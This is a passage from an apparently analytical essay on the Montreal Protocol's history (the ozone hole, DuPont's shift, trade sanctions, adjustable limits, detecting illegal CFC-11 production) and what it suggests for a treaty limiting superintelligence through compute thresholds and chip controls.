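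Governments agreed to cut CFCs by half while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and less than three years later they agreed to eliminate them. By then the evidence was stronger, but companies had also made progress with substitutes. Still, Benedick, who led the US delegation in Montreal, wrote that governments "moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty" after the proof of March 1988. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the end of CFC production in industrial countries forward to 1996.

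### Whether the hole produced the treaty

Richard Benedick has been the leading advocate of the view that the Montreal Protocol was preventive. Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee that governments accepted substantial short-term costs to guard against dangers that "rested on scientific theories rather than on proven facts", whereas earlier environmental agreements had responded to harm that had already happened. He maintained that the ozone hole played no formal part in the negotiations, because scientists could not yet explain it and the delegates worked from forecasts that did not include it.

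The dates support him in one respect. Governments decided to continue talks on CFC limits, with 1987 as the target, two months before Farman and colleagues published their paper, so the hole cannot have caused those negotiations.

The ozone hole could still have affected what the delegates agreed. In her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*, the political scientist Karen Litfin argued that delegates could leave the hole off the agenda but could not forget about it, and that it made arguments for precaution persuasive to people who had previously dismissed them. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency helped by asking how much chlorine would accumulate instead of how much ozone would disappear. Anyone could calculate the chlorine from production figures, while experts kept changing their minds about the ozone loss that models predicted. In Litfin's view, the effect of the facts on policy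 depended on who presented them and how.

Several other sources give the hole an important role. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the Canadian think tank IISD, describes governments as "spurred on" by the discovery. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) lists it as a factor alongside the failure of the spray-can bans to solve the problem. On a podcast in 2025, Solomon recalled the hole's shock value as "unbelievable", and thought that fear of the hole and the prospect of lawsuits helped companies accept the treaty.

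Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives more weight to scientific assessments. According to his *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), governments and companies had spent years citing whichever national report suited them. That became much harder after 1986, when WMO, UNEP and several national agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists from many countries. Wardle, Kerr and McElroy note that it comprehensively analysed the threat from the two main CFCs and identified other substances that could deplete ozone. Its chapter on forecasts, WMO's *Model Predictions*, still ranked CFCs and related gases as the principal threat to ozone, even though the Academy's estimate had recently fallen to its lowest point.

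The assessment mattered partly because CFC production was growing again. Sales of spray cans had dropped in the United States, but other uses had multiplied, and world production was rising by several per cent a year. According to the National Academies, this growth was one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived. The low estimates of 1984 were based on constant releases, so they gave little reassurance if releases kept growing.

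All of this, along with DuPont's decision in 1986 to support international limits, happened within 30 months, so nobody can isolate the effect of the hole. Renewed growth and the joint assessment would probably have produced some agreement without it, but it is much less certain that the agreement would have gone beyond a freeze. At Vienna, before the hole was reported, governments had the theory and a decade of research but agreed on no limits. Benedick is right about what the delegates formally relied on, but they had all heard of the hole, so if he means that it had no influence on them, his claim is hard to believe.

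### Four meanings of "before harm"

Whether governments acted before harm depends on what counts as harm.

The Montreal Protocol did not come before any measured loss of ozone. Farman and colleagues had reported losses over Antarctica 28 months before the signing, and satellites had confirmed their result. The American spray-can ban and the Vienna Convention did come before that report, but the ban covered one use in one country and the convention contained no limits. If only losses over populated regions count, the treaty also came first, because the Ozone Trends Panel established those losses six months after the signing.

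The Montreal Protocol was signed only shortly before scientists attributed the ozone loss to CFCs. Most atmospheric chemists already suspected chlorine after the 1986 expedition, and aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements as the delegates signed. The International Science Council calls the treaty an early use of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger without waiting for full proof. That is fair, as long as it isn't taken to mean that governments had only a theory.

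The Montreal Protocol clearly came before any measured injury to health. No study had linked a single case of skin cancer to the loss of ozone, and none could have, because the cancers take decades to develop and sunbathing and travel have much larger effects on how many people get them. Ground instruments in the United States had recorded a slight fall in the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn between 1974 and 1985, perhaps because of air pollution near the stations. The ozone hole lay over Antarctica, which has almost no inhabitants.

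The treaty also came well before the worst damage, though it averted that damage only because governments kept strengthening it. Researchers have estimated what would have happened by simulating a "world avoided", in which nobody restricts CFCs. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar holes lasted all year, and in the 2050s ozone collapsed in the lower stratosphere over the tropics. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers.

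The International Science Council cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide by 2030. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it will prevent a total of 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths in the United States alone, counting people born as late as 2100.

These figures compare no controls with the full series of later amendments, so they don't show the effect of the 1987 treaty alone. Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated that effect separately in *Nature* in 1996. They calculated that skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe would quadruple by 2100 without any restrictions and double under the original Montreal terms. Under the terms agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, the increase would peak at almost 10 per cent around 2060 and then decline. So the 1987 treaty on its own would have postponed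 much of the damage without preventing it.

The world-avoided studies also assume that nothing else would have slowed the growth of CFCs. Americans had cut back on spray cans before any law required it, and at some point a much larger ozone hole would presumably have alarmed everyone. The simulations are better evidence of how dangerous CFCs were than of how much worse off the world would be if the Montreal conference had failed.

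### Popular retellings

Popular accounts tend to simplify this sequence. AI risk proponents are most likely to encounter the version in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology. According to the episode notes, "all 198 UN member nations" agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals responsible, two years after the ozone hole was discovered.

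The number is wrong for any year. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and has 193 now. The figure of 198 is the number of parties to the treaty today, including the European Union and a few states outside the UN. The notes include a correction that makes the same mistake. It states that one of the hosts, Tristan Harris, gave the number of signatories as 190 when "it was actually 198".

In the transcript of Your Undivided Attention's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, the guest, Solomon, gives a much more accurate figure, saying that "some 25 countries" came on board at the start. She understates the terms, however, recalling only a freeze on production and a hope of cutting it later. The freeze was the first step, but the 1987 text also contained the 50 per cent cut.

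The Montreal Protocol began with modest limits agreed by a small group of countries that included most of the large producers. The rest joined over the following two decades, and China and India did not join until the early 1990s. Believing that the whole world signed at once makes the precedent look more impressive but harder to repeat, and may lead a proponent to conclude that an AI treaty needs every country from the beginning. The actual history is more encouraging for anyone who would like a few leading AI countries to start.

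Starting the story in 1985 also makes governments look faster than they were. They signed the Montreal Protocol two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, but 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. CFCs continued to accumulate for most of that time. Someone who warns about AI today is in a position more like Molina and Rowland's in 1974 than Farman's in 1985.

Other accounts make the science look more settled than it was. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) states that the 1985 report found CFCs "were to blame" for the hole, but Farman and colleagues had only suggested this. The International Science Council writes that scientists discovered in the mid-1970s that the ozone layer was thinning, but they had only predicted it, and ground measurements still showed no decline in 1981. The National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation*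 calls the 1985 finding "the first unmistakable sign" of human-induced change in the global environment, but scientists were still arguing about whether humans had caused the hole when the negotiators met.

These slips fit what Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, describes as the conventional wisdom, in which scientists first become certain, the public then demands action, and governments and companies respond. But Americans stopped buying spray cans in the mid-1970s because of a theory, and governments signed the treaty before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole.

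### Acting on theory alone

The clearest case of governments restricting CFCs on theory alone is therefore the American spray-can ban, which was also about as easy as such a measure can be. Deodorants, antiperspirants and hair sprays accounted for more than half of worldwide CFC releases, and home refrigerators for less than 1 per cent, so regulators could remove a large part of the problem without restricting anything people badly needed. Among the alternatives, hydrocarbon propellants burn easily and pumps give a coarser spray. But if the theory had turned out to be false, consumers would have lost a little convenience and some manufacturers would have lost money.

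Most other countries did not follow the US ban with their own, and growth in other uses eventually exceeded the reduction it achieved. The United States took a cheap measure on the basis of theory alone, but governments did not jointly take an expensive one until there was also an alarming observation.

The theory of ozone depletion was unusually well supported, given that nobody had yet observed the loss it predicted. By 1982 chemists had checked its main steps in the laboratory and in the stratosphere, and they were mainly uncertain about how much ozone would be lost. The argument that people could lose control of advanced AI is at an earlier stage, because researchers have no equivalent of a reaction rate from which to calculate what a much more capable system would do.

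The changing estimates still offer proponents some support, because a falling estimate of danger is weak reassurance when the people making it know they have left something out. A government that had waited for the experts to agree on a number would have felt reassured in 1984, when the estimate was at its lowest but a third of the springtime ozone over Halley had already gone. The forecasters were wrong about where and how soon the loss would appear, and how large it would be, because they had left out a kind of reaction that Molina and Rowland had mentioned as unexplored ten years earlier.

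But an omitted process could also have made CFCs less harmful than the models suggested, and Cicerone thought in 1982 that the estimates might move in either direction. Early action was justified because the danger might be large, a delay would make it hard to reverse, and the first step cost little. People who warn about AI risk can use the spray-can ban to defend similar low-cost first steps, such as requiring companies to report dangerous test results.

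The Montreal Protocol is less useful to those who want governments to ban superintelligence before anything has visibly gone wrong. By 1987, instruments on the ground and in orbit had measured an ozone hole the size of a continent, and governments responded by agreeing to cut CFCs by half over 11 years. The hole was an almost ideal warning because it was enormous, easy to show on a map, and over Antarctica, where it harmed hardly anyone. An early failure of advanced AI might provide a similar warning, but nobody can count on it doing so little harm.

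## Why producers and governments accepted the ozone treaty

Alarm about the ozone hole only partly explains the Montreal Protocol. The largest maker of CFCs came out in favour of limits, and countries that had hardly used the gases gave up the chance to use more. An OECD review from the 1990s points to the treaty's design, including its funding, its procedure for tightening limits and its restrictions on trade. Others point to the small number of producers and the prospect of substitutes. DeSombre warns in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that this experience was "remarkably particular". If the same conditions don't hold for AI, the treaty is a poor guide to what governments will do about it.

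### Few producers

In 1985 DuPont had about 27 per cent of the world market for CFCs and half of the American market, according to Smith (1998). Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than six major producers, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a figure of 15 manufacturers in all. Governments therefore had few companies to win over. Those companies could also expect to dominate the market for CFC substitutes, because these would be harder to make. The losers were mostly small producers, many of them in developing countries.

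For AI, the usual evidence of concentration is that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the leading computing power. This figure is the sum of two estimates in a preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI Panel, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The report estimates that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. These estimates leave out smaller and unknown clusters, and they count machines by where they are, whoever owns them. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) went further than the report by describing the 90 per cent as a share of the computing power that trains the most capable systems, since many large clusters spend much of their time running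 finished models for customers.

Even fewer companies supply the hardware for these clusters. According to the UN AI Panel, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in the supply chain. These companies include ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC in East Asia, which manufactures the most advanced chips; and NVIDIA in the United States, which designs AI chips. By comparison, DuPont had 27 per cent of the CFC market in 1985.

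AI models have more developers than ozone-depleting chemicals had producers. The panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else, though only a handful of developers have trained frontier models. The bigger, political difference is that the leading AI developers are divided between two rivals, the United States and China, while the five companies that Smith places at the ozone negotiations came from allied countries (the United States, Britain, France and Italy).

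### DuPont and the search for substitutes

In the mid-1970s DuPont promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The company left it to itself to decide which evidence was reputable. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, cites a July 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

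DuPont nevertheless spent $3 million to $4 million a year after 1974 looking for alternatives. By 1980 it had found several compounds that would work in some uses. Then estimates of ozone loss fell, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and the company stopped spending on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more, which was true as long as customers could still buy CFCs.

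CFCs had meanwhile become a poor business. The patents had expired in the 1940s. DuPont had lost about a third of its CFC sales to the American spray-can ban, which also left the industry with too many factories. Maxwell and Briscoe report that inflation-adjusted prices did not rise for more than a decade. CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, only 2 per cent of its revenue.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the ozone models with CFC production growing instead of staying constant, and nearly every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Steed thought strict American rules were coming unless the industry moved first. That September, DuPont announced that it supported an international protocol to limit CFC emissions. It said alternatives could be on sale in volume in roughly five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". That would allow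 time to test for toxicity, build new factories and redesign equipment.

DuPont still did not want a ban. It favoured a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten, and it preferred a weaker treaty to a stricter American law that would not bind its European rivals. When senators asked it to stop production, it replied early in 1988 that severe cuts were unwarranted. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings in March, and DuPont decided on a complete phase-out the following week. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that the company's letter to the senators gave no date. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995, which it said was at the US government's request.

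DuPont's executives maintained that the company had based its decision on science alone. One of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had seen the commercial case two years earlier. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with fewer competitors and better margins. Customers could afford the increase because the coolant was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. But no firm could sell such expensive chemicals unless governments took the cheap ones off the market.

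DuPont's research budget supports their reading. According to Smith, the company's spending on substitutes did not reach its normal share of sales until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. But the science mattered too, because it made regulation likely, which made the market for substitutes worth investing in. The investment returned less than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the replacements. Electronics firms didn't wait for a new solvent and either switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

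Governments signed the Montreal Protocol when the main replacements for CFCs were still laboratory candidates, although people often say that existing substitutes made the treaty possible. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials still expected alternatives for key uses to be at least five years away. The treaty spurred the development of substitutes at least as much as it depended on them. This helps people who warn about AI risk, since they can ask for limits on superintelligence before a replacement is finished, but they do need a plausible candidate and a company that expects to profit from it.

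### Substitutes for superintelligence

The obvious candidate is narrow AI, which does one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and the UN AI Panel reports that more than three million researchers use its results. Another candidate is AI that answers questions but does not act. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. A third option is to keep today's general-purpose systems without building more capable ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, favors this option. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also allows exemptions for applications such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

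Critics object that all of these alternatives give up the capability that buyers want. People who bought refrigerators wanted them to be cold and did not care whether the coolant contained chlorine, so chemists could remove the chlorine without losing what buyers wanted. Businesses want AI agents because agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and that independence also makes them hard to control. Having to hand every step back to a person makes an AI adviser safer but also slower.

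This objection is strong against using non-agentic AI as a general replacement, but weaker when the buyer wants a particular result. A drug company that wants a molecule may be satisfied with a narrow system that can find one. No one knows how much of the demand for advanced AI is of this kind, but AI companies are investing as though it were the smaller part.

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas general-purpose models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, with its income from advertising, looks more like DuPont, but it has shown no sign of wanting a ban that would let it sell something else.

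DuPont's other motives have closer parallels in AI. The company feared stricter domestic law, and it didn't want to accept limits that its competitors could ignore. AI executives who say they would slow down if everyone else did are describing the second problem, and a treaty is one way to solve it. Maxwell and Briscoe advise environmentalists to look for companies that stand to gain from regulation, and call such an alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy". In AI, those companies might be firms that sell testing or secure hardware, but none of them has nearly as much influence as DuPont had.

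### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The economist Scott Barrett puts more emphasis on enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty must at once persuade countries to join, make members comply, and require deep emissions cuts. Achieving only one or two of these is easy. For example, almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention and every member complied with it, but it did not oblige any of them to reduce emissions.

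The Montreal Protocol dealt with the first problem by restricting trade with countries that did not join. The left column below follows the 1987 text in UNEP's *Article 4*, and the right column gives the closest equivalent an AI treaty could contain.

| Measure against non-members, 1987 | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Ban imports of CFCs from them | Block AI models and online AI services from them |
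| Ban imports of listed products that contain CFCs | Ban devices and software with such models built in |
| Study whether to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them | Ban goods and services that people produced with the help of AI |
| Discourage exports to them of technology for making or using CFCs | Withhold AI chips and the machines that make them |

Barrett distinguishes two purposes of trade restrictions. They can stop production from moving to countries without limits, and they can make staying out of a treaty so unattractive that countries join. The pressure to join the ozone treaty grew with its membership, because once most of the large producers belonged, a country outside had few places to buy CFCs or sell refrigerators that used them. The treaty also exempted any outsider that could show it was keeping to the limits, so countries did not face restrictions merely for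 failing to sign.

A trade threat works only if the other side believes it. Barrett gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union drew up retaliatory tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election. The United States backed down before the EU's tariffs took effect. Threats against CFC producers were believable because a treaty member that shut out foreign CFCs was protecting its own manufacturers.

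The summary of Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) credits the ozone treaty's success partly to "credible sanctions". Duncan Brack's study *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade provisions did much to attract members. The effect of these provisions is hard to separate from that of financial aid, because governments agreed on the aid in 1990, the year the first import bans began.

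The bottom row of the table is the most practical for AI. A chip is a physical object that few companies can make, but nobody can reliably tell whether AI helped to write a report or a piece of software. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls show that a government can withhold the key hardware at some cost to its own industry. They are a poor model for a treaty because their purpose is to keep a rival behind. Any country could escape the ozone restrictions by meeting the same limits as everyone else, but China cannot end the chip controls by accepting limits on AI.

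Certification would restore that way out. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Members would not export chips to uncertified countries or import anything from them that depended on AI. MIRI's draft is harsher and reserves AI chips and chip factories for countries that have joined. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a later version of MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly everyone else, through benefits where possible and economic sanctions where necessary.

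That is plausible for most countries, which cannot make advanced chips themselves. It does not explain how the United States and China would come to lead the coalition. Neither can cut off the other the way members of the ozone treaty could cut off a small country that wanted refrigerators. The threat of isolation works only after the main producers have agreed.

A treaty on CFCs can also work even if trade restrictions leave a few holdouts, because one small producer does limited damage. MIRI's draft treats a single superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable in danger to a large nuclear exchange. On that view, trade measures can only reduce the number of countries that need watching, so the draft also provides for "Protective Actions".

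### Money and extra time for poorer countries

Many developing countries had little reason to join the 1987 treaty, even though it allowed them to delay compliance by ten years. Industrial countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, and developing countries thought it unfair to pay to fix a problem that others had mostly caused. But their own CFC use was growing fast, so the treaty would eventually have failed without them.

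In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the "incremental costs" of compliance, such as the added expense of converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant, but not the cost of the factory itself. The Stimson Center puts total contributions at $5 billion by November 2023, or very roughly $150 million a year. The committee that spends the money has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so donors cannot outvote recipients.

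The Stimson Center credits the fund with helping to attract China. India had worried about depending on foreign technology and wanted access to the new chemicals as well as money. The industrial countries promised to make technology transfers easier but refused to force companies such as DuPont to license their processes.

There are proposals for sharing the benefits of AI, but none yet that would pay countries to accept limits on it. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the UN AI Panel mentions as one way to help countries that lack computing power, data and skilled staff. The fund would help these countries get more AI without requiring them to accept limits in return. Scher and colleagues suggest something closer to the Montreal bargain, which is to offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

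Most countries could accept such an offer without giving up much, since they would receive useful technology for promising not to build something they currently cannot build. But the Multilateral Fund moved money from rich countries, which had the most CFCs, to poor ones. In an agreement to stop short of superintelligence, the United States and China would have the most to give up, and it is hard to see who could compensate them. Nor could compensation be based on a known cost, like that of converting a factory, because nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to the country that got it safely.

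Extra time to comply transfers to AI even less well. Ten more years of small-scale CFC use added an amount of chlorine that scientists could calculate and other countries could tolerate. A grace period makes sense for duties such as reporting and safety testing in countries where nobody trains frontier models, but in a ban on superintelligence it would let countries build what the treaty is meant to prevent.

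### Limits that could change without a new treaty

Under most treaties, a change binds a country only after that country ratifies it, which can take years. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for substances it already covers. Members first try to reach a consensus on a new limit. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, which under the current text must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. The new limit normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new substance still requires an amendment, which countries must ratify.

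In London, governments used an adjustment to turn the 50 per cent cut in the five main CFCs into a phase-out, and an amendment to add the other gases and the fund. Governments review the controls at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. A government could sign a modest treaty in 1987 knowing that its terms would be revised as the evidence changed, although it was also accepting terms it had not yet seen.

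Draft AI treaties copy this feature and need it more. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. MIRI's draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is already above the 10²⁴ limit.

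A tonne of a given CFC destroys as much ozone in one year as in the next, all else being equal, but a given amount of computation produces a more capable model every year, as programmers find better methods. Suppose that training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate that Bengio and colleagues reported. A threshold T₀ must then shrink after t years to

T(t) = T₀ / 2.5ᵗ

to keep holding models at the same level. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to come down to about 6 × 10²². If members reviewed it only every four years, as the ozone treaty requires, a developer at the limit could gain the equivalent of a 39-fold increase in computation between one review and the next.

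Some proposals therefore call for a yearly meeting, and one analysis that Scholefield and colleagues cite would revise thresholds every couple of months. MIRI's draft would allow the head of a new international agency to change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it by consensus or, if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours, by majority vote. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, and this would slow the drift if the restriction worked.

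The drawback of this speed is that other countries could outvote the United States on a rule that governed its largest companies, because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on MIRI's council but no veto. Scher and colleagues instead start with a council led by the United States and China, and add other countries as necessary. That reflects the balance of power more realistically, though two rivals on a small council might easily block each other. The ozone treaty's members accepted majority votes on a few industrial chemicals whose replacements were getting cheaper. They might have been less willing to accept such votes on a technology that their armed forces wanted.

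The European Union's AI Act already has an adjustable threshold for AI. It applies special duties, such as testing, to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and officials can change that number without passing a new act. However, the threshold does not forbid anyone to build a larger model.

### Military and commercial value

One objection underlies many of these differences, which is that no country could expect refrigerants to give it a decisive advantage over its enemies. The whole CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988, and a government that gave up the gases risked some higher prices and unhappy manufacturers. Advanced AI may affect intelligence work, cyberattacks, weapons design and the growth of entire economies. The UN AI Panel reports that countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for their autonomy and national security. Scher and colleagues concede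 that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Proponents reply that the same few companies still make the key hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments that controlled the supply could limit who builds one. In this respect AI is a better candidate for control than most military technologies, and arguably than CFCs, which many chemical firms could have learned to make.

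The reply is a good answer to people who say that no agreement could be enforced, but it does much less to show that the governments in charge of the hardware would want one. CFC production was concentrated in companies that had come to see a future in other products, while ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA profit from every additional chip. Scher and colleagues warn that the chip supply chain could become less concentrated the longer governments wait. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

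So far the United States and China have been moving apart. In July 2026 Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described a summer of meetings that included the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That dialogue brought all 193 UN member states together in Geneva, but in November neither country signed the Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety.

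The ozone treaty began without most of the world's countries, but its first members included most of the large producers, and they agreed to make cuts of set percentages by set dates. The UN AI Panel finds that AI rules differ widely between countries, with no shared mechanism for managing risk. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that they judge too dangerous, but they set the thresholds themselves, without outside verification. DuPont's promise to act on "reputable evidence" also let it judge for itself when to act, and it took 13 years to decide to stop making CFCs.

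## How violations of a ban are detected

Members of the Montreal Protocol must report how much of each controlled substance they produce. According to those reports, the world had made almost no CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, since 2006, and the treaty banned its production completely from 2010. In 2018 scientists concluded from air samples that somebody was probably still making it. An AI treaty would also need an independent check on members' reports, since the United States and China have little reason to believe each other.

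### Calculating emissions from air samples

CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the globe, so samples from a few remote places show how much the whole atmosphere contains. Staff from NOAA and its partners fill pairs of flasks about once a week at 12 such sites, including the South Pole and Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They take the samples when the wind brings clean air, and measurements from the two flasks typically differ by no more than about 0.1 per cent.

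Scientists can work out emissions of a banned gas by comparing how fast it would disappear from the air without new emissions with how fast it actually does. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used a lifetime of 57.5 years, which means that about 1.7 per cent of the gas breaks down each year. Between 2002 and 2012 its concentration fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 0.9 per cent or so. The air held roughly 6 million tonnes, and 0.9 per cent of that is 54,000 tonnes a year, the same figure they got from a fuller model.

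Emissions on that scale could occur without any cheating, because old foams and cooling equipment still contained about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, which leaks out over decades. A violation would show up as a rise in emissions when these stores should have been running down.

The method's main weakness is uncertainty about the lifetime, which could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. But a wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for all years in the same direction, so scientists know changes in emissions more precisely than their level. The estimate for 2019 is 52,000 tonnes, give or take 10,000, while the estimated drop from 2018 is 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000.

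### The CFC-11 violation

The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012, although forecasters had expected the gas to disappear faster after the ban. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012, an increase of about a quarter.

Scientists first had to consider innocent explanations for the apparent increase in emissions. The stratosphere might have been destroying less of the gas because air was circulating differently, but simulations suggested that this could account for at most half of the increase. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions did. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as before. Demolition should also have released the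 gas in rich countries first, but American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was unreported production.

After 2012, autumn air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii that was rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, which suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from there too. Hawaii is too far from eastern Asia for measurements to locate the source much more precisely, so Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Pollution reaches these stations in plumes, which show up as short spikes above the normal level. The researchers used weather data to simulate the path of each plume and worked out which pattern of emissions would produce the spikes. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of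 CFCs back to eastern China* reports an increase of around 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives revised figures for the whole episode:

| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
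| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2018 (China: 2014–2017) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Air samples could not identify the factories, or even the industry, so people had to investigate on the ground. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and the authorities had closed some illegal plants. Emissions of two related chemicals did help to show that factories were making CFC-11 and not just releasing old stock. CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, and the process usually yields some CFC-12 as well. Eastern China's emissions of both these chemicals followed a similar course to its emissions of CFC-11.

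China stepped up inspections and enforcement in 2018 and 2019. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) thought that such measures, in China and elsewhere, probably explained the fall in global CFC-11 emissions over those years (*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*). Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the fall. Nobody has identified the other sources, because the monitoring stations cover too little of the world. Paul Newman of NASA later said that emissions had returned to expected levels, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that China's emissions of CFC-12, a related gas, had also kept falling (*Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*).

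Much of the illegal gas has never reached the air. If manufacturers used it in foam, as seems likely, they may have made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, and between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes were still in the foam at the start of 2020. Chinese inspectors found much less production than that. Air sampling proved that someone had broken the ban, but the size of the violation remained uncertain by a factor of four or more.

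Detection was also slow. Emissions rose from about 2013, but Montzka and colleagues did not submit their paper until November 2017 and published it in May 2018, about five years after the rise began. Rigby and colleagues traced the main source a year later. The delay was partly because the yearly change was small and a few years of unusual winds could have caused a similar one.

The delay did limited harm because CFC-11 damages ozone gradually. If the decline continues, the illegal production will raise the amount of chlorine in the air by less than 2.5 per cent. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes the episode as a wake-up call about monitoring. Ray Weiss, one of the scientists involved, told the University of Bristol (2021) that the treaty's members were extending measurements to more regions. But in September 2026 WMO warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's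 long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### What inspectors could observe about AI

Training a model releases no distinctive substance that a neighbouring country could detect in air samples. Draft treaties therefore provide for monitoring the equipment. Scher and colleagues propose combining several complementary kinds of evidence.
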